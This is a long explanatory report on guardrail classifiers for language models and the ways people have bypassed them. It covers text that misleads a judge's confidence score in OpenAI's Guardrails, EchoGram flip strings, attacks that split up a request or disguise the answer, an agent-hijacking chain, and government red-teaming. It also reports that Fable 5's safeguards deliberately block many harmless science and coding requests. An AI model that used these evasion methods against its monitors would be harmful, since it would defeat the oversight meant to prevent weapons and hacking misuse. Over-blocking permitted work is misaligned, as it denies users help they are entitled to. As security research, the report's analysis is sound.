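On 6 October 2025 OpenAI released Guardrails, a software package for developers. Several of its checks use a general-purpose language model to judge whether a text is an attack, much as the best classifier in McKenzie and colleagues' tests did. On 10 October, two researchers at HiddenLayer, a security company that sells competing protection, published a method for bypassing two of these checks.

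### A confidence score in writing

Guardrails came out with AgentKit, OpenAI's toolkit for building AI agents. Developers choose which checks it runs on a model's input and output text. Some checks look for patterns, such as personal data or unapproved web addresses, and one calls OpenAI's existing moderation classifier. The checks for jailbreaks, prompt injection, off-topic questions and unsupported claims send the text to a second language model to judge.

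According to OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection*, the default judge is gpt-4.1-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4.1, and the default threshold is 0.7. Zenity Labs' *Breaking down AgentKit's Guardrails* reprints part of the judge's instructions. Under these instructions, the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether the text tries to get around a model's rules, and a confidence between 0 and 1.

Prompt Guard's score also lies between 0 and 1, but software calculates it from the network's raw values for each label. The judge writes its confidence as part of its answer. If I stands for the instructions, x for the text to check and M for the language model, then

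s(x) = the number written in M(I + x),

and the attacker controls x. Anything in x that affects what the model writes can change the score, including a statement about how to score it.

According to OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, the prompt injection check uses a judge to compare each of an agent's tool calls, such as a request to fetch a web page, with the user's goal before the call runs. The judge then examines the data that the call returns. If the user asked about the weather in Tokyo, a call that wires money should trigger the check.

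In documentation from January 2026, OpenAI compares four jailbreak judges on a random sample of 4,000 conversations. Half were jailbreaks from public collections, and half were harmless conversations that GPT-4.1 had expanded from single prompts.

| Judge | AUC | Jailbreaks caught at a 1% false-positive rate | Median time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini (default) | 0.928 | 0% | 1.5 s |
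| gpt-4.1 | 0.999 | 100% | 3.0 s |
| gpt-5-mini | 0.813 | 0% | 7.1 s |
| gpt-5 | 0.994 | 99.7% | 7.4 s |

The default judge could catch 90% of the jailbreaks with 96.8% of its alarms correct, which implies a false-positive rate of about 3%. It probably gave the harmless conversations it flagged the same high confidence as most of the attacks, so no threshold could lower the false-positive rate to 1% without letting all the attacks through. The larger gpt-4.1 did far better but took about twice as long.

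The default prompt injection judge caught 98.6% of the bad cases in a set of 1,000 synthetic samples, at a 1% false-positive rate. OpenAI describes these cases as unrelated tool calls, harmful operations and leaked data, and doesn't mention text written to mislead the judge.

### Two worked examples

McCauley and Schulz (2025), in *Same Model, Different Hat*, tested the jailbreak and prompt injection checks with the default judge and threshold. To test the jailbreak check, they requested help with a biological weapon using a jailbreak that HiddenLayer had published earlier, which combines role-play with encoded text. The judge classified this as a jailbreak with a confidence of 0.95, and Guardrails blocked it. The researchers then added text containing false information about the scoring. The confidence score fell to 0.675, just under the threshold, and the protected model gave the harmful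 instructions.

To confirm that they had manipulated the score, McCauley and Schulz lowered the threshold to 0.6, and Guardrails blocked the same prompt. The judge had therefore probably still labelled it a jailbreak, but with less confidence. A developer who blocked on the verdict alone might have stopped this prompt, though the attacker could then have tried to change the verdict. An attacker could also respond to a lower threshold by aiming for a lower score.

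In the second example, a web page contained hidden instructions for an agent to send a user's secret to an outside address. The judge again flagged the attack with 95% confidence. After the researchers added similar misleading text to the page, the judge stopped flagging the attack and the agent tried to send the secret.

McCauley and Schulz reported one successful example for each check. They didn't measure a success rate or try another judge, so a developer can't learn from their post how often the method works or whether paying for gpt-4.1 would have stopped it. Their examples do show that the default configuration could fail within four days of release.

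Zenity Labs, the research group of another security company, bypassed checks that don't use a language model as a judge. The personal-data check missed an identity number in an unusual format, and the moderation check missed a toxic sentence with altered spelling. The same kind of spelling change had worked on Perspective more than eight years earlier. Zenity Labs argued that attackers could also manipulate the jailbreak judge, but did not describe a test of it.

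Neither McCauley and Schulz nor Malwarebytes' *Researchers break OpenAI guardrails* (2025) quotes a reply from OpenAI. Malwarebytes points out that OpenAI had warned developers in a December 2023 guide that language models used as guardrails have the same vulnerabilities as the models they protect.

In March 2026 the TypeScript version of OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* still listed gpt-4.1-mini and 0.7 as defaults, and OpenAI still labelled the Python package a preview. According to the documentation, the judge reads up to ten turns of a conversation by default, which should help with gradual attacks but doesn't stop the text being judged from influencing the score. OpenAI's undated *Agentic governance cookbook* recommends testing the checks with adversarial prompts and using the results to tune them.

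### Would a different judge help?

McCauley and Schulz blame the use of the same type of model for both jobs, since an attack that works on one should work on the other. Their example only partly supports this. HiddenLayer had presented the original jailbreak as effective against all major language models, yet the judge flagged it with high confidence, so the researchers had to add text aimed specifically at the judge.

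The simpler problem is that untrusted text influenced the judge's score. Any language model that receives its instructions and the attacker's text in one input may follow the attacker's text instead, so buying the judge from another company wouldn't remove this problem. A developer could train the judge to ignore instructions in the text it checks, or calculate the score from the model's internal values rather than from its written output.

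Models from different companies can share weaknesses, however. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes JudgeDeceiver, an attack on judges that choose the best of several answers. The attack searches for text that minimizes a weighted sum of three penalties. One is high when the judge chooses a different answer, another when success depends on the answer's place in the list, and the third when the text looks unnatural. Text optimized on the open model Llama 3 8B succeeded 88% of the time against Claude 3 Sonnet and 79% against GPT-4. Both targets are old, and choosing an answer is a different task from detecting a jailbreak, but the result suggests that using a judge from another company would give limited protection.

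*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern with newer attacks. An adaptive attack on five judges succeeded up to 73.8% of the time, and between 50.5% and 62.6% of attacks carried over from one open model to another. Attacks in the judge's system prompt worked considerably better than attacks in user content, which is normally the only part an outsider can write. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that robustness varied substantially between prompt templates, so a developer might get some protection by rewriting the judge's instructions without replacing the model.

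Calculating the verdict from internal values doesn't make it safe either. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, studied judges that answer yes or no to whether a response is acceptable. The verdict depends on

F = z_no − z_yes,

the difference between the network's raw values for the two words. The judge answers yes when F is negative. Li and colleagues searched for short, fairly ordinary strings that make F negative for responses the judge should reject. When they could only append a string to the response, they changed the verdict 58.1% of the time on a judge called Omni-Judge, 27.5% on Llama 3.2 3B, and at most 23% on judges from the Qwen and Gemma families. So the choice of judge made a considerable difference, at least for these strings.

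Retraining also reduced the share of bad responses that Omni-Judge wrongly approved, from 32.3% to 10.0%. When the researchers tried nearly 4,000 new strings on the retrained judge, the rate was 12.3%. This last figure is a better guide to future attacks, but it doesn't cover an attacker who repeats the search against the retrained judge.

The three researchers had developed the method at Palo Alto Networks. In March 2026 the company's Unit 42 published *Auditing the Gatekeepers*, which presents the method as a threat to safety judges. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Discover Major Security Gaps in LLM Guardrails* reports that the tool interacts with a judge only as a user would. But Li and colleagues describe a search that relies on the model's next-token probabilities, which many products don't show their users.

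### EchoGram

In November 2025 HiddenLayer published *EchoGram* (Schulz and Yeung, 2025), which describes another attack. Adding certain short strings, often meaningless, to a prompt changes a classifier's verdict without giving the judge any instructions. The language model behind the classifier usually ignores the strings and processes the original request.

Schulz and Yeung attribute the weakness to training data. Developers often take harmless examples from one set of public collections and attacks from another. If a string is much more common in the harmless collections, a classifier may learn to treat it as a sign that a prompt is harmless. An attacker can look for such strings by comparing public datasets, or by testing the vocabulary of a classifier with open weights. Schulz and Yeung rank the candidates by how many of the classifier's verdicts on 100 test prompts each one flips.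 Separating instructions from untrusted text wouldn't help here, because the string only has to resemble something in the training data.

They demonstrated the method on an older version of HiddenLayer's own classifier, an unnamed commercial one and Qwen3Guard, a family of open guardrail models from Alibaba. On the smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, single strings worked only occasionally, but a combination of two flipped many more verdicts. The same combination also worked on the 4-billion-parameter version, so a larger model alone didn't fix the problem. They also showed that harmless sentences could trigger alarms in an open-source injection classifier. An attacker could use such sentences to overwhelm a security team with false reports.

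Schulz and Yeung give examples rather than overall success rates. They suggest that attackers could reuse one string across many platforms, but they demonstrated transfer only between two sizes of the same guardrail. They also claim the method threatens the guardrails around models like GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. Hackread's *EchoGram Flaw Bypasses Guardrails in Major LLMs* added GPT-5.1 to the list. But Schulz and Yeung's post doesn't identify a guardrail from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google among those they tested. GPT-4o appears in a demonstration only as the model behind the guardrail.

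### OpenAI publishes a judge

On 29 October 2025, between HiddenLayer's two reports, OpenAI released two open-weight safety judges, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the models receive a written policy together with the text to classify, reason about how the policy applies, and give a conclusion. A developer can therefore change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the model as they would a conventional classifier, which infers its rules from thousands of labelled examples.

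The models are open versions of an approach OpenAI uses internally in a tool called Safety Reasoner. Reasoning is slow, so for some subjects small classifiers first select the texts that Safety Reasoner will review. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the computing power.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which a model had to label each text under several policies at once. The larger safeguard model got every label right for 46.3% of the texts and the smaller one for 43.6%, compared with about 32% for the general-purpose models OpenAI had built them from. Safety Reasoner reached 52.2%. OpenAI acknowledges that a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better.

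The same report gives reason to doubt that these models resist manipulation well. In one test, the system's instructions forbade the model to output a certain phrase unless a secret condition was met, and the user's message tried to get the phrase anyway. The 120b safeguard model passed 72.8% of these tests, compared with 78.0% for its general-purpose counterpart. For the 20b models, the rates were 51.2% and 63.9%. OpenAI says it doesn't know why the safeguard models tended to do worse, and that obeying the right instructions matters less in a model not meant for chatting with users. But a model used as a judge also has to follow its developer's instructions while reading text from an attacker. The test didn't use the models as classifiers, so it shows only that they may have a similar weakness in that role.

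*CourtGuard* (2026), which proposes a rival guardrail, tested gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on harmful prompts disguised in nine ways. The model detected between 78.8% and 98.0% of the prompts for eight of the disguises and none for the ninth. The rival systems built on the same general-purpose model also scored zero on the ninth, so the problem may lie in that part of the test. The general-purpose gpt-oss-20b, working as an ordinary judge, detected between 36.1% and 88.0% on the other eight. Training a model specifically for classification seems to have helped considerably, at least against a fixed set of attacks.

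Cisco's *How safe are gpt-oss-safeguard models* reports much worse figures. Attacks spread over several messages succeeded 78.57% of the time against the larger safeguard model and 91.84% against the smaller one. But Cisco, which sells its own guardrails, tested the models as chatbots, a use OpenAI advises against. The rates measure how often the models could be made to misbehave in conversation, and are weak evidence of how many attacks they would miss as classifiers.

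### Who benefits from a published classifier

David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the Mila institute, told Fortune that publishing gpt-oss-safeguard would make it easier to develop ways around this and similar safeguards (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's new safety tools*). The attack that McKenzie and colleagues developed on a stand-in supports his concern about similar systems.

Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expected some problems in the short term but stronger defences in the long run, because more researchers could find and repair weaknesses. He also thought OpenAI probably considered the risk to its own models low, since it has other safeguards and people who continually test them. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued that determined attackers would succeed anyway, so developers might as well have a tool that stops less determined ones. He said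 one method had bypassed the safeguards of all major developers about 95% of the time, but did not give enough detail to check the figure.

It is uncertain how much attackers can learn about OpenAI's own safeguards from the open models, because Safety Reasoner is a different model with its own policies. The written policy may also make an attack harder to transfer between companies that use the open models. An attacker could download the whole Prompt Guard classifier, but a company using gpt-oss-safeguard can keep its policy private, so an attacker who downloads the model still has to guess the rules. This should matter most for attacks that exploit a gap in a particular policy, and least for attacks that make the model ignore its instructions altogether.

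John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told VentureBeat that one company's view of safety could become entrenched if the whole industry adopted OpenAI's standards. Developers can write their own definitions of harm for the models, which partly addresses his concern, but OpenAI's training still shapes how the models interpret those definitions. When Nolan asked OpenAI about the criticism of the release, its representatives referred her to the launch post and the technical report.

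## May 2025 to spring 2026: redesigned classifiers and tests by government institutes

Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May 2025, was the first new flagship model that Anthropic protected with its constitutional classifiers. Anthropic's safety policy requires stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, for models that could significantly help people with a basic science education to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company applied these protections as a precaution because it had not established whether Opus 4 was that capable.

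The classifiers were meant only to block extended help with such weapons. Anthropic didn't try to stop jailbreaks that work on only a few questions, or to withhold single facts that anyone can look up. It expected people to find new jailbreaks, and planned to detect and fix them as they appeared.

### The deployed classifiers and the bounty

According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the classifiers in the product were smaller than those in the February challenge and had a lower target for false positives, so they might be easier to get past. For static tests, Anthropic applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 biology questions, which gave about 10,000 prompts, and the classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. They blocked 98.3% of the attacks from earlier bounty testing that had drawn detailed answers, while an older version blocked 93.1%.

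Outsiders were already attacking the new classifiers before the release. Anthropic ran a bounty on Claude 3.7 Sonnet until 18 May and moved the participants to Opus 4 four days later. *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic*, an article from around the launch, reports that the company's bounty had so far produced one universal jailbreak. Anthropic fixed the weakness and paid the finder $25,000.

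Anthropic judged whether its rewards were high enough by assuming that a skilled attacker needs about 50 hours, which made the top payment of $26,000 worth $520 an hour. The four people who had passed every level of the February challenge also averaged 50 hours, and each had needed at least an estimated 33. These figures describe one successful attacker's effort much better than the average of 925 hours per full pass.

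By March 2026 the maximum reward was $35,000. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) also requires participants to get the company's permission before publishing a jailbreak, even one the company has already fixed. Outsiders therefore have little way of counting the bypasses of these classifiers or checking the fixes, and depend mostly on what Anthropic chooses to publish.

### How fast Anthropic could repair a weakness

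In a product, unlike in the February challenge, Anthropic could retrain the classifiers after each newly discovered attack. It tested this approach on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red teaming. It split the prompts by date, had a language model write variations on the attacks in the older half, and trained a new classifier on those variations. The attack success rate on the newer half fell from 11% to 0.53%.

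Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation one or two hours, although putting a new classifier into the product could take days. Retraining also raised false positives on a set of difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. The people who wrote the newer prompts had been attacking the old classifier, so the test doesn't measure how quickly they would have found a way around the retrained one. Anthropic expected that some attacks would need a new design, which could take weeks or months.

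The company predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in five to ten. If people publish such jailbreaks at a rate of r per day and each works for d days before the repair, then, as long as they don't overlap, the exposed share of the time is

exposure = r · d.

If each repair takes five days, Anthropic's prediction would hold with one public jailbreak every 25 to 50 days. This calculation excludes jailbreaks that their finders keep secret, which work until Anthropic notices them.

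A jailbroken model may also be less useful than one without safeguards. Anthropic asked 24 people with science backgrounds but no experience in biology to spend up to 16 hours planning how to obtain an infectious virus. Eight could use only internet search, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. The jailbreak group's plans were no better than the internet group's, while the group with the unguarded model did significantly better. With only eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbroken model. It also tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warns against assuming that others reduce a model's abilities as much.

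### Government testers and the classifiers' blind spots

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) attacked the classifiers with much more help than bounty participants normally get. Anthropic gave them early prototypes, models with and without safeguards, descriptions of the design, lists of forbidden requests and direct access to the classifiers' scores. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) summarizes what they found before and after deployment.

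Some early classifiers allowed harmful text if it carried a false note that a human had reviewed it, a weakness similar to the one McCauley and Schulz exploited in OpenAI's Guardrails. Ciphers, substituted characters and harmful strings split into harmless-looking pieces also got past the classifiers. Anthropic patched the false-note weakness and used the other findings to improve detection.

One universal jailbreak encoded harmful exchanges in a way that the classifiers didn't recognize. In response, Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack instead of patching the one example. The company didn't describe the new structure at the time, but the redesign that Cunningham and colleagues published in January 2026 addresses attacks of this kind.

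They divide the attacks that beat the older classifiers into two types. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a forbidden request through harmless material, such as a large body of code, and the model puts them back together. In an output obfuscation attack, the attacker gets the model to disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings". An attacker can combine the two so that neither the prompt nor the answer looks harmful by itself.

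The older system blocked a prompt x with an answer y if

s_in(x) ≥ t_in or s_out(y) ≥ t_out.

Each score depends on only one of the two texts, so no thresholds can separate a real answer about flavorings from a coded one. The exchange classifier calculates a single score s(x, y) from both texts. It should also help against reconstruction attacks, because the model often starts its answer by reassembling the hidden request in a form that resembles ciphers the classifier can already detect.

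Anthropic's existing input classifier worked well when it also received the answer, so Anthropic didn't need a new training method. But the input classifier was a larger model than the old output classifier, so the new arrangement needed about 50% more computing power than the old pair.

### A cheap first stage

The next version reduced that cost with the two-stage cascade of a small and a larger classifier. If the small classifier costs c₁ per exchange, the larger one c₂, and the small one passes on a share f of the traffic, the average cost is

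C = c₁ + f · c₂.

Anthropic's first stage used about a third as much compute per input as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore used roughly 43% (0.33 + 0.10) of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything, and the first stage accounted for about 77% of the cascade's compute.

The complete system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but much of the saving came from a newer model and better software rather than from the cascade. With those changes, the second-stage classifier on its own already used three times less compute.

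A cascade gives less protection than the same two classifiers would if either could block a request. An attack that fools the first stage never reaches the second. If the first stage misses a share m₁ of attacks, and the second misses a share m₂ of those it receives, the system misses

m₁ + (1 − m₁) · m₂.

If each classifier misses 1% of attacks, the cascade misses about 2%, more than either classifier alone. The first stage therefore needs a very low threshold, which is acceptable because its false alarms don't block anybody. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their collection.

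### Probes on the model's activations

In the final version, a linear probe replaced the small classifier. As Claude processes each token, every layer of its network produces activations, the intermediate numbers from which it calculates the next token. The probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results. If a_t stands for the activations of all layers at token t, w for the weights and b for a constant, the probability of harm is

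p_t = σ(w · a_t + b),

where σ is the sigmoid function. Claude has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing extra. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that such a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

As with the earlier output classifier, each training exchange has one label for the whole text, which would push up the scores of harmless openings. To prevent this and other false alarms, Cunningham and colleagues first averaged the probe's raw values over 16 tokens at a time, which keeps one odd token from setting off an alarm. They then weighted the error at each position t by

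w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_u / τ), summed over all positions u,

where z_t is the averaged raw value and τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the highest values dominate. In a harmful exchange, the probe can now rate the innocent opening as innocent at almost no cost, provided it recognizes the harm later. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm gets a large weight and a large penalty. That suits a system in which one alarm ends the answer.

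The best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks in a set of about 7,000 exchanges from human red teaming. It nearly matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 but raised more false alarms on harmless science questions.

The final system passes about 5.5% of traffic from the probe to the Haiku classifier and decides with a weighted sum of their raw values,

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

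In its summary of the redesign, Anthropic argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal states than its output. That may be true, but the results for the probe alone come from recorded attacks by people who weren't trying to fool a probe. The red teaming described below gives better evidence because participants attacked the whole system, including the probe.

### What the improvement was measured against

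Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions in bounties with eight questions each. They called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five questions, it got an answer that scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's. The costs in the table are relative to the older pair of classifiers.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused | Computing cost |
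|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Single exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to the computing power needed for Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the classifiers it described in early 2025.

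The reduction in refusals depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% is the statistically uncertain increase in refusals from the early 2025 test. The drop is about 32% when measured against Anthropic's later version of the same two-classifier design, which refused 0.073% of real traffic. The final system refused slightly more traffic than the two intermediate ones. Its 0.05% rate comes from a month of a trial deployment in which the classifiers scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

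The robustness figures are based on very few discovered vulnerabilities. Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. If the oldest and newest systems were equally robust and discoveries came at random, a difference at least this large in the new system's favour would occur about 15% of the time. The case is stronger for the three new designs together, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the oldest system. Chance alone would produce an advantage that large about 4.5% of the time. These calculations ignore differences in the bounties' questions and rewards.

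Anthropic's statement that nobody found a universal jailbreak of the final system depends on how "universal jailbreak" is defined. No attack got the system to answer all eight questions in even half the detail of an unguarded model. But Cunningham and colleagues elsewhere define a universal jailbreak as one that works consistently on a majority of the target questions, and the one high-risk vulnerability yielded answers to at least six of the eight.

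Cunningham and colleagues also disclose that experts outside the bounty used substantial effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade. Bounty participants had found none that gave nearly as much detail as an unguarded model, so they had missed weaknesses that better-equipped attackers could find. Some weaknesses were in the surrounding software, as in Anthropic's first bounty. The researchers recommend testing the complete system because such errors can defeat even a perfect classifier.

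Anthropic began using the upgraded system in early 2026, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

### Tests of OpenAI's safeguards

The UK institute began attacking OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a weekly cycle of attack and repair that produced more than a dozen detailed reports. The institute found universal jailbreaks against the monitoring models, by hand and with automated techniques, and OpenAI used them to train and measure improvements. The institute also found settings under which harmful text could enter or leave the product unchecked, a problem that better classifiers would not have fixed.

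The testers could read the monitoring models' reasoning, and OpenAI had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. They still found universal attacks near the end of testing, but developing these required sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms. According to OpenAI, the institute believes an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before finishing.

CAISI found two software flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. The flaws at first seemed impossible to exploit, but the testers combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent and got past several AI-based protections. The complete attack worked about half the time. It could have given an attacker control of the computers the agent could reach in that session and access to websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

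### Ten minutes, seven hours, six hours

The best-known measure of progress from these tests is the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has found one in every system it has tested. Getting answers about biological misuse took an expert 10 minutes with one model and over seven hours, about 40 times as long, with another released six months later. The institute did not name either model.

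In spring 2026 the institute tested GPT-5.5's protections against malicious hacking requests. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that developing a universal jailbreak took six hours. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks where the model acts as an agent over many steps (also reported in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

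| Safeguards | Subject | Attackers | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's February 2025 challenge | Chemical weapons | Four participants who passed every level | 50 hours on average |
| Anthropic's separate classifiers, later version | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Bounty participants | 27 hours on average for four jailbreaks |
| Anthropic's exchange classifier | The same | Bounty participant | 100 hours for one jailbreak |
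| Unnamed model | Biological misuse | UK institute | 10 minutes |
| Unnamed model, six months later | Biological misuse | UK institute | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5 | Malicious hacking | UK institute | 6 hours |

These times don't form a single trend, because the expert in the 10-minute test found and applied an attack that was already public, while the expert in the seven-hour test had to invent one. The difference shows that the second developer had blocked the known attack, which matters a great deal against people who copy jailbreaks from the internet. But we can't tell how much harder inventing an attack had become, because nobody measured how long that would have taken on the first model.

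The two models may also come from different companies. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's tests, Davies mentions recent models from different providers that took about 30 minutes and about five hours to jailbreak. On a single model, biological requests took about five hours and other harmful requests about 10 minutes. Attack times can therefore differ by a factor of 10 or 30 without any change over time, and Davies calls them "a pretty rough metric". The GPT-5.5 result concerns hacking, which has many legitimate uses in security work. The institute thinks such subjects are harder to defend without blocking useful work, so six hours on hacking might represent either more or less progress than seven hours on biology.

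Differences in access and skill make the hours harder to interpret. Government testers could see scores and design documents that outsiders can't, so an equally skilled outsider would probably need longer. The institute expects a novice to need far longer still. Davies says the institute's attackers have also improved, so the increase in hours may understate how much stronger the defences became. The self-reported bounty figures come from people with less access and a financial reason to keep trying.

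Automation could reduce the expert hours an attack takes without any defence becoming weaker. By September 2025 the government testers had built a system that turned a weak jailbreak of Anthropic's classifiers into an effective universal one by refining it step by step. In 2026 the UK institute used an automated attack against classifiers that companies had already deployed. A program can try thousands of variations unattended, so the expert's hours no longer account for most of the work. The number of blocked requests before the first success would then be a better measure, since each blocked request gives the company a chance to notice the attack.

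Better safeguards also depend on continued effort by developers. The institute found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, meaning ability accounted for less than 10% of the variation). It attributes the gains to the effort developers put into particular defences, such as extra classifiers for biological misuse. Penligent, a security company, reports that, according to OpenAI's documentation for the later GPT-5.6, the UK institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before launch and developed some of them in only hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

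## June to December 2026: Claude Fable 5, a disputed bypass and a government order

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stricter safeguards, including classifiers for biology and cybersecurity. Anyone who got past these safeguards could use abilities that Anthropic had decided to keep from the public.

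In April, Anthropic had released its first model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, only to cyber defenders and providers of critical software, through Project Glasswing. In the launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that such models present significant risks. Dianne Na Penn, an Anthropic head of product management, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it felt more confident about its guardrails.

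The two models' system card, a technical report on their abilities and risks, shows how much depended on the classifiers. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scores far higher than Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable public model, on tests of skills such as writing exploits (code that uses a security flaw). Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers flag the tests as hacking and send them to that model.

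### Fallback and safety margin

Opus 4.8 answers most of the requests that a classifier flags in high-risk fields. A user whose harmless request is flagged therefore usually gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal.

This affects where a developer should set the threshold. Suppose that blocking a harmless request costs c, that answering a harmful one costs L, and that a given request is harmful with probability p. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

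p · L > (1 − p) · c, or equivalently p > c / (c + L).

If c is 1 and L is 99, the system should block every request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. If the fallback model halves c, the harm from a false alarm, the threshold falls to about 0.5%. If a more capable model also doubles L, the damage from a missed attack, the threshold falls to about 0.25%. These numbers are illustrative, but both changes favour blocking more requests.

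Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this zone the safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, though it expected the false positives to frustrate users.

After the events of June, Anthropic published a list of what the cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block. It has four categories:

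| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Break-in tests, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
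| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, fixing simple or already identified flaws | Allow, with some false positives |

A request to find a flaw can belong to the second or the third category, depending on what other models can do. A classifier has to infer the category from the text, and the correct category can change when a competitor releases a better model.

The wide margins affected science as well as programming. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, but 55.56% if refusals counted as failures. The safeguards must therefore have intervened on at least 37% of the questions. In Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark for AI agents, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% on those that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The combined rate was 22.0%, so the safeguards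 must have diverted about 15% of the tasks.

In the month before launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards. Its own teams, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organizations then spent thousands of hours attacking them, and bounty participants spent more than 1,000 hours. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), no tester had found a universal jailbreak. The company expected people to find narrower jailbreaks and thought someone would probably find a universal one eventually. It kept customer data for 30 days to detect and investigate attacks.

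### Pliny's claim

On 10 June, the day after the release, Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5. Pliny, who had skipped levels of Anthropic's 2025 demo because of a website bug, said a method using several AI agents had extracted useful information from the model about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny also posted screenshots and what was supposedly Fable 5's system prompt.

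Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. A spokesperson told SecurityWeek (*Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*) that the method got the model to continue after it had refused, which works on nearly all language models. The classifiers run separately from the model and keep working after it complies. The company also said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5, that the others contained only general, publicly available information, and that a wider review of recent use had found no successful attack on the safeguards.

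The distinction between the model's refusals and the classifiers is sound, and screenshots can't show which of them an attacker has bypassed. A leaked system prompt can't either, since the classifiers don't protect the prompt. However, Anthropic was judging its own product from records that outsiders can't see, and it counted something as a true jailbreak only if it gave meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. A classifier could let through a text it was meant to block without the text giving that much help. The public evidence and Anthropic's denial therefore leave open whether Pliny got any such text past a classifier.

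### Amazon's warning and the order

The government acted on a different claim, which came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also sells access to Claude through its cloud service. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its own researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards in testing, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

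| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
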